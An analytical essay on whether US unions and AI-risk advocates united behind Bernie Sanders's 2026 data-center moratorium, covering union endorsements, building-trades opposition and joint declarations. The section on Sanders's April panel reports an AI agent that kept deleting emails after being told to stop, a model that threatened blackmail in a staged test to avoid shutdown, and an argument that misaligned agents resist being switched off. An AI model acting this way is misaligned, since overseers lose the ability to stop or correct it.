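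Unions have mostly dealt with AI in contract negotiations. Hollywood's actors and writers both went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The actors won the right to refuse digital replicas of themselves and to be paid for any they allow. Studios may not replace writers with generative AI or make them rewrite AI scripts, a job that usually pays less than original work. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees.

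These contracts let AI spread through the industry as long as the workers consent and get paid. A union that has won such terms has something to lose by backing a halt that its employers hate, and the terms do nothing for taxi drivers or call-center workers. But a union can bargain over AI and still take political action on it. SAG-AFTRA won its AI protections in 2023 and endorsed SB 1047 the following year.

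Williams relied mainly on Merchant for the claim that labor had no common aim. If someone asked the head of the AFL-CIO what they wanted from AI policy, Merchant said, "I don't think there would be a clear answer". He thought labor had not yet turned its worries about AI into "a movement with clearly defined goals and win conditions".

Merchant knows the subject well, but he is a journalist, and Williams quoted no union official. Interviews like these can show that people disagree and why, but not how many union members find talk of extinction alienating or whether their leaders would let that decide which bills to support. How the AFL-CIO and its member unions responded to the moratorium is better evidence than one observer's guess.

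The lack of a single demand also matters less early in a campaign than later. Trazzi's conditional pause left out the technical details, and Williams thought this had helped bring more people together. Sanders's moratorium could attract people in the same way, because everyone who wants construction to stop can support it for now, although they would start to disagree when somebody offered to restart construction.

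The industry can settle with some of its opponents one at a time. If a company promised a county that it would pay for every new power line, cool its servers with air, and build with union labor, the neighbors and the construction unions might accept. AI-risk advocates would gain nothing, because the company would train the same models in the same building. The industry has started to try this approach. Heatmap's *How the Tech Industry Is Responding to Data Center Backlash* reports that Microsoft pledged in January 2026 to pay more for the electricity its data centers use. A few months earlier, Microsoft had listed "community opposition, local moratoriums, and hyper-local dissent" as risks in a securities filing, Fortune (2026) reported.

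This is a stronger reason for doubt than the one Williams stressed. The bill's eight conditions partly address it, since meeting one group's demands would not be enough to end the moratorium. But the conditions hold the alliance together only if each group refuses a separate deal.

### Whether local campaigners stop when they win

Howell is a good test of the third premise because the opponents won. Williams wrote that the town issued a six-month moratorium in November and that the developer later withdrew. But the moratorium applied only to future proposals, not to this project, and the township board could waive it, according to The Livingston Post's *Data center opponents say rezoning request withdrawal gives control back to township*.

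The prospect of losing a vote more likely stopped the project. The township and county planning commissions had both recommended against the rezoning, and the board had scheduled a hearing for December 8. If the board had rejected the rezoning, the developer would have had to wait a year before trying again, according to WHMI's *Data Center Moratorium Enacted In Howell Township*. The developer withdrew hours before the hearing.

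Opponents noticed that this allowed the developer to return. In *Developer Pauses Application, Township Meeting Still On!*, Prebenda (2025) told people following an online petition that the withdrawal was "a tactical pause, not a final decision". More than 3,700 people had signed the petition, according to Planet Detroit (2025). So at least some campaigners in Howell kept going, but their concern was still the same 1,000 acres. That is very different from campaigning for a national halt, especially one meant to protect humanity from superintelligence.

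Williams also pointed out that a local victory may only move a project. After a developer withdrew a plan in Matthews, North Carolina, it proposed a similar one a hundred miles north, in Stokes County. A reader objected that these were hardly the same project, since the Matthews site covered 120 acres and the Stokes County site 1,800. If the reader is right, the developer may have wanted the larger site anyway.

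Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted 14 states with proposals for statewide moratoriums in the first quarter, with sponsors from both parties. It also found that the number of active opposition groups had more than doubled, with groups in 49 states. These counts are good evidence that opposition is growing, but they don't show whether people stay involved. The number of groups would rise even if every group dissolved after its first victory, as long as new ones formed faster. To find out, someone would have to follow the same campaigners for a year or two after they won.

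### Cancellations and growth at the same time

Williams's evidence that local campaigns work came from Heatmap, a climate and energy news site. It found that local opposition had led developers to cancel at least 25 data-center projects in 2025, up from six in 2024 and two in 2023. Of the 25 cancellations, 21 came in the second half of 2025. Together, the 25 projects would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts and cost more than $50 billion. About 40% of projects that faced sustained opposition were canceled. But Heatmap found opposition to only 99 of 770 planned projects, or about one in eight.

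The campaigns have since become much more costly for the industry. According to Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026), about half of the projects that met local opposition in 2026 had been cancelled by early October. Developers dropped about $130 billion of investment in the third quarter, more than in all of 2025. The true dollar totals are probably higher, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned cost.

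Other trackers give very different numbers, depending on what they include. Data Center Watch counted 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, including delayed ones. The Water Foundation's figure for the same quarter is 20 projects worth $41 billion, counting only cancellations. A firm called Relae counted 16 stopped projects in the third quarter, according to *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026).

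The $260 billion equals about a third of the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expected to spend in 2026, but that comparison overstates how much of the boom opponents had stopped. The companies would have spent the $260 billion over several years, many proposals fail early for various reasons, and a developer can take its money to another county. Opponents also lose some fights. According to Fortune (2026), construction of a $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after residents voted against it.

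The amount of data-center capacity under construction in North America nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, so Williams was correct to forecast that the industry would keep growing. But this is weak evidence for the argument that a coalition would be hard to build, because the industry can grow whether or not its opponents unite. Unions and AI-risk advocates could form a close alliance and still lose to companies with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend. Scattered local groups could also do the industry a lot of damage without forming an alliance. To judge whether the coalition came together, we have to look at what the groups did with each other.

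### How to measure an alliance

The table lists five ways organizations can cooperate, from the weakest commitment to the strongest.

| Step | What would count | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Shared appearance | A union and an AI-risk group speak at the same rally or press conference | An afternoon, and perhaps some complaints from members |
| Joint statement | Both sign the same text | Each accepts wording it would not have chosen |
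| Formal endorsement of the same bill | Both officially back one named bill | Each has to defend the parts its members dislike |
| Joint lobbying or election spending | Both put staff or money behind the bill, or behind the same candidates because of it | Money and political favors they can't use for anything else |
| Votes in Congress | Senators or representatives vote for the bill | Politicians risk donors and perhaps their seats |

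By April 6, unions and AI-risk advocates had already reached the third step once, when SAG-AFTRA endorsed SB 1047. But that bill would have set safety rules for AI companies without halting anything. The London march was a shared appearance, though the AI-risk group's partner was a left-leaning campaign, not a union. AI-risk advocates and Sanders's allies had spent money supporting rival candidates in a Democratic primary.

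An endorsement from the building trades would be much stronger evidence of support than one from actors, because electricians and pipefitters would lose work if construction halted, while actors would lose little. An endorsement is also easier to give when the bill has no chance of passing, because the union's members will never have to live with the result. Money and staff time are therefore better evidence than a name on a press release.

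Two groups with similar complaints have not formed an alliance if they back different bills. A union president who speaks only in a personal capacity has not committed the union. If union households and people worried about extinction give the same answer in a poll, that shows only that an alliance might find supporters.

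## Unions and the moratorium, April to December 2026

On April 16, ten days after Williams's article appeared, Sanders held a press conference on Capitol Hill with six labor leaders: Liz Shuler of the AFL-CIO, Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers (UAW), Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), Becky Pringle of the National Education Association, Sara Nelson of the Association of Flight Attendants, and Jamie Brown of National Nurses United. He wanted their help pressing Congress for a data-center moratorium, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows*. But the slogan on the lectern was "AI MUST BENEFIT WORKERS", and most of the speakers asked for something milder than a halt.

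### What the leaders asked for

Shuler called the race to advance AI at all costs "reckless and dangerous". She urged workers to fight for AI protections in their contracts and asked Washington for safeguards against sudden job losses, according to the Miami Herald's *Sanders and Fain warn that AI, like NAFTA, could kill American jobs*. In an April 28 speech covered in Broadband Breakfast's *AFL-CIO President Calls AI 'Single Biggest Threat to Working People'* (2026), she said labor was "not anti-technology" but "anti-greed", and called for laws to limit workplace surveillance, prevent algorithmic discrimination, and stop employers from firing people "by app".

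Merchant had doubted that Shuler, the head of the AFL-CIO, could say clearly what the federation wanted from AI policy. She did so within the month, but none of her demands required anyone to stop building. The demands were also easy for 65 unions to agree on. In an AFL-CIO survey of more than 1,200 workers, 95% said a human should make decisions on hiring, firing and pay, and 94% wanted to know if AI was monitoring them. Only 7% said their employer had disclosed such monitoring.

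Fain compared AI to NAFTA, the 1990s trade agreement that many union members blame for the loss of factory jobs. Politicians had promised new jobs and retraining then too, he said, and the result was the Rust Belt. He called AI "a nonstarter" if it was meant to "finish the job". He asked for a fair share of the profits and a 32-hour week.

Julia Shapero reported in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers* that Pringle, responding to Melania Trump's recent appearance with a humanoid robot at a White House education event, said robots could not replace human teachers. Weingarten asked why unions should have to handle AI "contract by contract" when it was a national issue. Her question complicates Williams's picture of unions that mostly want better contracts. She also said that people, not robots and chatbots, should be running society. AI-risk advocates could have said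 the same, but in AFT's account she was talking about the power of billionaires and the value of human skills, not about machines escaping control.

Nelson and Brown were the only two leaders at the event who explicitly supported a slowdown, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). "We're not going to take one step forward until regulation is in place," Nelson said. Brown called the growth of data centers a crisis for public health, the environment and workers' rights. None of the six leaders represented a building trades union or an AI-risk organization.

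### Who endorsed the bill

In a fact sheet dated April 6, *Artificial Intelligence (A.I.) Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), National Nurses United asked every member of Congress to cosponsor the bill. It described the bill as "a pause on A.I. development" and repeated Sanders's phrase about "the future of humanity", but most of its complaints were about hospitals. The union said managers were using AI to set staffing levels, write care plans and monitor nurses, and it feared they would use it to replace nurses' judgment. Some of its evidence was thin. It attributed to hospital executives the claim that software from the data company Palantir manages 21% of US hospital beds, but its footnote cites a social media post by Palantir's chief technology officer.

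Nurses in many places already had contracts that forbade hospitals from replacing their judgment with AI, but their union also wanted a moratorium. Supporting one was probably easier for the union because hospitals don't build data centers and have much less reason than a studio or a construction firm to punish a union for it.

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) endorsed the bill by mid-June. The AAUP argued that universities were signing expensive contracts with AI companies even though technology executives admitted they had no clear educational use in mind. It also said the moratorium would help keep humanity safe, and it hoped to build momentum across industries together with the nurses.

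The flight attendants' union did not formally endorse the bill, although Nelson told Bloomberg Law that "we got to slow down". The AFT did not endorse it either, even though the AAUP is an affiliate. "We did not call for the moratorium," Weingarten told reporters in May. She said her union was "deferring to the AFL-CIO", which gave the building trades some influence over what nearly 2 million teachers and other members would support.

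In July, delegates to the AFT's convention adopted *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, which demands enforceable limits on data centers' carbon emissions and water use, a "tech tax" on large technology companies, and a ban on companion chatbots for children under 16. It also defends workers' right to refuse AI systems that employers adopt without consulting them. These demands cover most of what child-safety campaigners, environmentalists and unions were asking for, but they don't include a moratorium.

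The public employees' union AFSCME came closer in August, when its delegates approved Resolution 23. It says that the union and its affiliates "should consider supporting state and local moratoriums" where they need time to assess the effects of construction. The reasons are mostly local, such as water supplies, electricity bills, noise and tax breaks. The convention also backed a four-day, 32-hour week, according to AFSCME's *30 convention resolutions passed* (2026). Delegates therefore shared one of Sanders's remedies for AI but did not adopt his national halt.

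| Union | Spoke on April 16? | Main concern | Position on a data-center moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Nurses United | Yes | AI in place of nurses' judgment | Endorsed Sanders's bill |
| AAUP (professors) | No | AI contracts imposed by administrators; job losses | Endorsed Sanders's bill |
| Association of Flight Attendants | Yes | Monitoring and job losses | President wants to slow down; no formal endorsement |
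| AFSCME (public employees) | No | Water, electricity bills, tax breaks | Affiliates should consider backing state and local ones |
| AFT (teachers) | Yes | Children, teachers' jobs, billionaires' power | Did not call for one; deferred to the AFL-CIO |
| National Education Association (teachers) | Yes | Robots in place of teachers | Did not explicitly back a slowdown at the event |
| UAW (auto workers) | Yes | A repeat of NAFTA | Did not explicitly back a slowdown at the event |
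| AFL-CIO (federation) | Yes | Surveillance and job losses | Wants data centers built with union labor |
| IBEW (electricians) | No | Construction jobs | Opposes all bans |
| United Association (plumbers and pipefitters) | No | Construction jobs | Opposes moratoriums at every level of government |

A union leader's appearance beside Sanders did not reliably indicate the union's position. Four of the six leaders on stage did not explicitly support a slowdown, while the professors' union endorsed the bill without taking part in the event. The two unions that endorsed the bill are also much smaller than the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), which has about 900,000 members and was by then campaigning against it.

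### What data centers are worth to the building trades

Data centers accounted for 2.3% of US construction spending in April 2026, an annual rate of about $50 billion, according to Census Bureau figures reported by Bloomberg Law. Their share of union work is probably larger. The Associated General Contractors of America, a trade group, estimates that roughly a third of data-center construction is union, compared with about 11% of construction workers overall. If data centers need as many workers per dollar as other projects, they provide about 7% of union construction work.

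For some unions, data centers' share of work is far higher, because the centers cluster in a few regions and need an unusual amount of wiring and piping. *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers* (Levy, 2026) cites an estimate by an official in Columbus, Ohio, that data centers take up at least 40% of local building trades' hours. For the electricians' local in Washington, D.C., the figure was at least 50%. Electrical subcontractors receive 45 to 70% of the cost of building a typical data center, according to IBEW's *‘Essential to the Future of AI’*. At April's rate of spending, that is $22 billion to $35 billion a year, though some of it goes to nonunion firms.

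The new demand for electricity also creates work at power plants. A boilermakers' local in southwestern Pennsylvania had taken on no apprentices for four years while plants in the area shut down, but it was now assembling a class of more than 200.

Nobody knows exactly how much data-center work union members do. The contractors' estimate assumes that data centers resemble other commercial buildings. Citing an internal survey, the United Association, which represents plumbers and pipefitters, says its members work on more than 90% of data centers. Both figures could be right, since a project with union pipefitters and nonunion workers in every other trade would count toward the 90%.

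The unions also have agreements to protect. In April, North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), the trades' umbrella organization, signed a labor agreement with OpenAI and Oracle for a data-center campus in Michigan. About 700 union members were working there by the summer, with thousands more expected, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026). Google gave $10 million to a union-backed training program for electricians, and NABTU expanded a training partnership with Microsoft. In August, NABTU added a training partnership with Meta. Public opinion of data centers had soured by then, as Andrew Hutchinson noted in *Meta partners with North America’s Building Trades Unions* (2026).

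Technology companies get political help in return. Mike Monroe, NABTU's chief of staff, told Bloomberg Law that unions help partly by talking to the community. "It's helpful to have us in the room," he said. The building trades had never joined the opposition movement, so these agreements did not split it, as separate deals with its members could have.

### The campaign against bans

In May the IBEW asked all its members to lobby Congress against "any bills that impose bans on data center construction" and to ask for strong labor standards instead. It gave members a toolkit for contacting their representatives and sent politicians a list of principles, headed by the claim that the union "is essential to the future of AI". Its legislative director said the list drew more responses from Capitol Hill than the union had ever received.

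The pipefitters' union was blunter. In late June Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, came out in favor of a national moratorium. The union's president, Mark McManus (2026), wrote to him on June 26 that this was "little more than pandering to extreme activists and special interests". He mentioned that the union had more than 1,000 members in Pallone's district. He opposed a halt but agreed that AI and data centers needed "meaningful guardrails". A week later the union urged members to fight back at the local, state and federal levels (United Association, *Rep. Pallone Pushes Data Center Moratorium; GP McManus Responds*, 2026).

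Unions had more effect in the states, where bills had a better chance of passing. Jason Plautz (2026) reported in *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* that union opposition helped defeat data-center regulations in Illinois and Pennsylvania. In Virginia, unions defended a sales tax exemption for the industry. In Maryland, Jason Ascher of the Mid-Atlantic Pipe Trades Association submitted testimony against a moratorium bill.

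Maine came closest to a controlled test of how unions respond to a moratorium. Unions there supported a bill to study possible restrictions on data centers. Lawmakers then added a temporary ban on new data centers while the study took place, and the unions withdrew their support. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed the bill.

Colorado's unions opposed a data center bill even though it contained no ban. State senator Cathy Kipp, a Democrat, wanted clean-energy requirements for data centers and added tax incentives to win labor's support. "We worked our butts off to give them what they said they wanted," she said, but the unions stayed opposed and she withdrew the bill in May. A labor coalition that campaigns for climate policy argued that construction would move to states like Wyoming, where data centers might burn fossil fuels. A national moratorium would prevent that shift because it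 would also apply in Wyoming, but construction workers would lose work across the country.

Levy describes a city council meeting in Joliet, Illinois, where union members sat in the front row with signs asking for a yes vote. A resident, Alicia Morales, complained that they had "bullied a lot of people" on the way in. At other meetings, union representatives were the only people in a packed room who spoke in favor of a project. Williams had worried about whether unions and local opponents would campaign together, and in these towns they campaigned against each other.

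### Why the union-jobs clause did not help

In theory, Sanders's bill offered the building trades a good deal, because data centers built after the moratorium would have to create union jobs. Suppose union members do a third of the work now and would do all of it afterwards, with construction resuming at the same pace. They would lose a third of a year's work for each year of the halt and gain an extra two-thirds for each year after it, so they would make up for a two-year halt in one year.

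The calculation is very different for a union that already does most of the work. If pipefitters did 90% of the piping in data centers, they would lose 0.9 of a year's work for each year of the halt and regain only 0.1 in each later year. They would need nine years to make up for a one-year halt. Their actual share is probably lower, since they can have members on 90% of projects without doing 90% of the work. Still, the unions that have benefited most from the boom have the least to gain from the clause.

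Both calculations also assume that the halt ends and the work comes back. The bill has no end date, and AI companies might have lost interest, moved abroad or run out of money by the time Congress finished. Union members would also need work during the halt. Todd Vachon, who directs a labor education program at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg Law that construction workers count on their union to find them the next job, and if there is no construction, they live on unemployment benefits until those run out. A halt would be especially hard on new apprentices, who need years of paid work to finish their training.

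The trades could also get labor standards without first accepting the halt Sanders wanted. In January, two months before Sanders introduced his bill, Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland proposed the Power for the People Act, which encourages data centers to supply their own power, cover the costs they impose and meet labor standards. Van Hollen had involved the building trades in drafting it, and NABTU (2026) praised its "clear, common-sense standards". Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, wrote his proposed standards with union leaders and included a minimum of 200 construction jobs per project. Other states were tying tax breaks or special electricity rates to union-friendly terms, according to the government-relations firm MultiState.

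McManus also told Levy in May that if his union refused to build data centers, "the data centers would still be getting built". That is a reasonable defense against people who want pipefitters to boycott the industry, but it doesn't work against Sanders's bill, which would stop nonunion builders too.

### The AFL-CIO's compromise

The AFL-CIO had to satisfy all these unions at its June convention in Minneapolis. Delegates easily passed a resolution, *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026), that deals with AI and data centers separately.

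The part on AI accuses "Big Tech billionaires" of pushing "untested and potentially dangerous technologies" into every part of society, and calls unregulated AI a "clear and present danger" to safety, privacy and democracy. It demands that working people decide "how and whether" companies develop and deploy AI. An AI-risk advocate could take the word "whether" as an opening. But the eight principles that follow cover matters such as collective bargaining, harmful uses of AI at work, copyright, training and civil rights, and the section never mentions extinction or loss of human control.

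The part on data centers is much calmer. The federation notes that they already employ tens of thousands of union members, and says that keeping the centers in the United States is important for privacy and national security. It would demand that union members build, operate and maintain them. Companies would have to pay their fair share of taxes and of energy and water costs, use less energy and water, and disclose more to the public. Sanders's bill includes several of these conditions, but under the federation's plan companies could keep building while Congress or the states wrote them into law.

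Several union leaders at the convention opposed a moratorium, according to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections*. One was Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO, which also represents workers outside construction. She argued that hospitals and universities would need the data centers. Shuler had said in April that choosing between workers and the environment was a "false choice", because good policy could benefit both. The professors used the same phrase to defend the moratorium. They argued that the choice between union jobs and democratic control of technology was false, because the country could have both if it stopped to write the rules first.

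Nelson thought the resolution fell short. She wanted "to get all of the unions in one room" to discuss how AI affected each industry, and to design a human-centered approach from the start instead of adding labor provisions to whatever companies chose to build. That would be a more ambitious labor policy, but it would not remove the conflict, because the electricians would still have the same interests.

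The federation had faced a similar conflict over climate change, which divided coal miners and construction workers from other unions. It eventually found a position they could share, which the June resolution reflects. The federation supports clean energy and international climate talks, but it also wants to meet the demand for electricity with "all sources of energy" and protect existing fossil fuel jobs. It wants workers who lose their jobs to new technology to get another union job of "equivalent quality". This position gives each group of members something without asking any of them to accept the immediate closure of their industry.

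That precedent is more encouraging for regulation than for a halt. An electrician who loses work on a gas plant might find some at a wind farm, but a moratorium offers no work to replace a lost data center job. Vachon also thought AI was harder for the federation to handle because "the actual technology is the threat". Climate policy endangered some members' jobs for a general benefit, while the work AI creates for one member may help an employer eliminate another's job.

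### Calls for common cause, and an alliance with OpenAI

Some writers on the labor left still thought the building trades could work with the opponents of data centers. In August, Ginny Hogan argued in Jacobin, a socialist magazine, that rising public opposition had strengthened the construction unions' bargaining position. She reasoned that AI companies needed allies, so the unions could demand more from them on safety, job protection and the distribution of profits. Her proposal is more realistic than asking electricians to support a halt, because they could win concessions while construction continues, but it also gives them a reason to keep the industry as a partner.

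A month later, five construction unions, representing electricians, pipefitters, sheet metal workers, ironworkers and insulators, joined OpenAI, the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank, and the data-center operator QTS in the American Infrastructure Alliance. Hans Nichols (2026) reports in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* that the multimillion-dollar group planned to help state and local governments write data-center standards in 2027 and hoped to prevent moratoriums in return. It started with campaigns in seven states, including Texas, Ohio and Pennsylvania.

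The alliance's poll found that 67% of Ohio respondents viewed data centers unfavorably and 18% favorably. Opinion reversed when respondents were asked about data centers that came with promises of low electricity costs, jobs and tax revenue. The alliance promotes data centers and so has reason to test flattering descriptions of them, but the result suggests that some opponents would accept data centers on those terms.

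Five unions had now joined a well-funded campaign with AI companies, against the policy that Sanders had asked labor to support.

Unions elsewhere were still divided in October. *Some Nevada unions love data centers* (Reynolds, 2026) reported that some unions in the state wanted more data centers and others wanted a moratorium, although the disagreement had not yet caused a serious rift. Nationally, the AFL-CIO was lobbying states to restrict how employers use AI to monitor workers. *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* (Bomey, 2026) reported that the Teamsters, who represent many drivers, wanted a human "safety operator" in every robotaxi and autonomous truck. That requirement would block a use of AI that directly threatens Teamsters members, and no electrician would lose a job because of it, so other unions can tolerate it more easily than a halt in construction.

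A week after the November elections, Portside published *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026) by Stephen Lerner, who helped lead the Justice for Janitors campaign in the 1980s and 1990s. Lerner called on unions to change sides. He argued that unions grow when they join a wider movement, and that opposition to data centers had become one of the largest in recent history. Merchant had said that talk of existential risk alienated some of the labor left, but Lerner included experts' warnings that AI could threaten "humanity itself" alongside the usual complaints about jobs and billionaires.

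Lerner's more original argument was that the data center boom could weaken the construction unions themselves. About 80% of construction workers belonged to unions at the end of the Second World War, and about 11% do now. Most unions used to have master agreements, which covered work across many projects. They now rely more on project labor agreements and send their limited membership to the projects that pay best, while nonunion firms take over the ordinary work. Lerner wrote that this happened in Washington, D.C., in the 1970s and 1980s, when construction of the Metro absorbed the city's union workers, and that data centers could have the same effect.

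The unions' response to the boom partly answers this. NABTU reported a record number of members and apprentices in 2025, so the trades are trying to expand their workforce as well as move it around. Whether that leaves them stronger depends on how much other union work the new members can find when data-center construction slows. If they can't find enough, Lerner will have been right about the danger, but a moratorium would bring on the same slump sooner. A moratorium would hurt the trades least if it came after the boom had ended on its own, because there would be much less construction left to stop.

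## AI-risk advocates and the left, 2024 to mid-2026

The construction unions found allies among AI companies. Several other unions worked with AI-risk groups, mostly by signing the same documents. During the same months, AI-risk advocates and parts of the left quarreled over a protest march, candidates for Congress, and whether Sanders should talk about extinction.

### Documents that both sides supported

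The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, was the first to act, endorsing SB 1047 in 2024. The California bill would have made companies test their most expensive AI models for catastrophic dangers and keep the ability to shut them down. It didn't address digital replicas or actors' pay, so the union was backing the AI-risk advocates' cause. Few American politicians have closer ties to that cause than Scott Wiener, the state senator who proposed the bill, according to Understanding AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

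A much broader agreement followed in 2026. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), grew out of a January meeting in New Orleans. FLI has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014. One of its founders, the physicist Max Tegmark, organized the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause. The declaration's 33 principles cover human control of AI, monopolies, children, privacy and the legal liability of AI companies.

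*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) announced the statement on March 4 and listed labor unions among the organizations behind it. The full list of signers, which accompanies the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *New Poll* (2026), includes three union bodies: the AFT, SAG-AFTRA, and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the federation's technology arm. The AFL-CIO itself did not sign. The AI-risk groups on the list include FLI, PauseAI, ControlAI and Encode. The list has hundreds of names, but some have little connection to AI policy, such as a sports photography website, so the few large organizations on it matter more than its length.

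The signers called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably". The wording is almost identical to a statement the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. Sanders quoted that statement in his data-center bill, though the bill would not enact the ban. So three weeks before he announced the bill, two large unions and an arm of the AFL-CIO had backed a stronger demand on superintelligence than his.

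The signers had not committed themselves to much, though, since they agreed only with "the spirit" of the principles. A teachers' union could have signed because of the principles on children without thinking hard about superintelligence. The declaration has no principle on collective bargaining, workplace monitoring or data centers. The AFL-CIO did not take up the ban afterwards, and its June resolution on AI never mentions loss of human control. The AFT's July resolution overlaps with the declaration mainly on children, for whom the union wanted a ban on companion chatbots.

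FLI also polled 1,004 likely voters on the principles in February, and 69% agreed with the ban on superintelligence while 9% disagreed. That was the lowest agreement for any principle in FLI's summary. By comparison, 85% agreed that people should be able to override AI systems. The pollsters asked about each principle separately and gave no opposing argument, which tends to raise agreement. Still, union leaders who signed had little reason to fear that their members would find the demand outlandish.

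Eight weeks later, AI-risk groups signed a labor letter to Congress about AI at work. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, sent it with three partners on April 28. The institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) lists the signers, who include the AFL-CIO, the AFT, the public employees' union AFSCME, the Service Employees, the Communications Workers and the western branch of the Writers Guild. Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which both campaign for AI safety rules, signed at the start. FLI added its name by May 7, after the letter had reached Congress.

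The letter is about discrimination, privacy and workers' livelihoods, not superintelligence or a pause. AI-risk groups did have a direct interest in one of its requests, that Congress treat federal AI law as a minimum and leave states free to go further. The Trump administration's March framework would have barred states from passing their own rules, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. SB 1047 was a state bill, and with Congress doing so little, both unions and AI-risk groups had better prospects in state legislatures such as California's.

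FLI also accepted language it might not have chosen, since the letter accuses the administration of "doing the bidding of tech oligarchs" and FLI was seeking conservative support. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, had endorsed the declaration, and in March Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had told state agencies to work with FLI on protecting families from AI companions. Signing a labor letter could have irritated those partners, though FLI reduced the risk by joining late.

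Set beside the unions' positions on Sanders's bill, the two documents reveal an odd pattern.

| Union body | Pro-Human Declaration | April letter to Congress | Sanders's March bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFL-CIO | Only its Tech Institute signed | Signed | Did not endorse |
| AFT (teachers) | Signed | Signed | Did not endorse |
| AFSCME (public employees) | Did not sign | Signed | Did not endorse; told affiliates to consider state and local moratoriums |
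| National Nurses United | Did not sign | Did not sign | Endorsed |
| AAUP (professors) | Did not sign | Did not sign | Endorsed |

The unions that endorsed the halt were not the ones that signed documents with AI-risk groups. The nurses' union belongs to the AFL-CIO and the professors' union to the AFT, so larger bodies had in a sense signed for them, but neither union signed in its own name. The most likely explanation is the building trades' interest in construction work. The AFL-CIO could sign a letter on workplace AI without upsetting the electricians because the letter contained no demand to stop building. Supporting a ban on superintelligence is nearly as unlikely to upset them, since it might eventually reduce demand for the very largest data centers but would not immediately close any construction sites.

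### Sanders and the researchers

In October 1982, as mayor of Burlington, Vermont, Sanders wrote to President Reagan that nuclear weapons could "destroy all life on the planet". Nat Purser recalled the letter in Asterisk and thought Sanders's alarm about AI was equally sincere. Purser pointed to Sanders's conversations with Geoffrey Hinton and with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about catastrophic risks from AI since the early 2000s.

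Sanders met with researchers in Berkeley in February, just before he added loss of control to his case for a moratorium. The timing suggests that the meeting mattered, though probably by strengthening a worry he already had, since Hinton had told him in 2025 that machines would become smarter than people.

On April 29, thirteen days after his press conference with the union leaders, Sanders held a panel on the risk of human extinction from AI. He livestreamed it from the Capitol for about 75 minutes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026). His guests were Tegmark; David Krueger, a University of Montreal professor who had helped organize the San Francisco protest in March; and two Chinese researchers who joined by video, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University.

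Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* includes a transcript. Sanders opened with lost jobs, young people's mental health, privacy and elections, then turned to a development that "could have an even more frightening impact". He asked whether Hinton was exaggerating in putting the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. Tegmark thought the risk was much higher than 20% if AI stayed unregulated, and Krueger put it above 50% if nobody acted. These estimates are personal judgments, and nobody has a way to measure the risk.

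Krueger explained how people might lose control. Companies are building agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, but developers don't know how to reliably give them the right goals. An agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to stop people from shutting it down, because it could not reach the goal once it was off. Krueger gave the example of an agent that did little harm but kept deleting a Meta researcher's emails after repeated orders to stop. Tegmark described an experiment with a staged scenario, in which a model threatened to reveal an executive's affair after learning that he was about to shut it down.

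Zeng shared the concern about superintelligence but did not think disaster was the natural outcome. He hoped future systems could learn compassion if people first became kinder to other species. He also worried that people misunderstand current AI, which in his view processes information without understanding it. Xue objected to the idea of a race between the United States and China and said the two countries could work together on safety standards.

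The Chinese guests drew most of the criticism. Fox News said Sanders was under scrutiny for "cozying up" to Chinese officials, a Washington Post editorial called his ideas on cooperation a dangerous "fantasy", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the real threat was letting another country set the global standard. Such criticism could have made Sanders a more awkward partner for the AFL-CIO, which in June cited national security as a reason to build data centers at home. It carries much less weight now that the Trump administration has, according to Axios, announced its own dialogue on AI with China following a September summit.

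Krueger wrote afterwards that Sanders had principles and deserved respect even from people who disagreed with him. He had not expected Sanders to become the most outspoken politician on extinction risk, and hoped Sanders's warnings would reach "the parts of the left-wing that still think AI is all hype". He had not given up on Trump either. His lesson from the panel was to keep talking to opponents, and he recalled arguing with Yoshua Bengio for years before Bengio came to share his fears.

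The panel included no union leader, and no AI-risk organization had been on stage on April 16. Within two weeks, Sanders had convened both groups he hoped to unite, but at separate events.

### AI-risk groups and the March bill

AI-risk groups' positions on the bill are harder to establish than those of unions. The March announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders lists no outside endorsers. *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026), which followed in June, lists none either, although the nurses and professors had both endorsed the bill by then. An AI-risk group's absence from either announcement therefore doesn't show that it had refused to endorse the bill.

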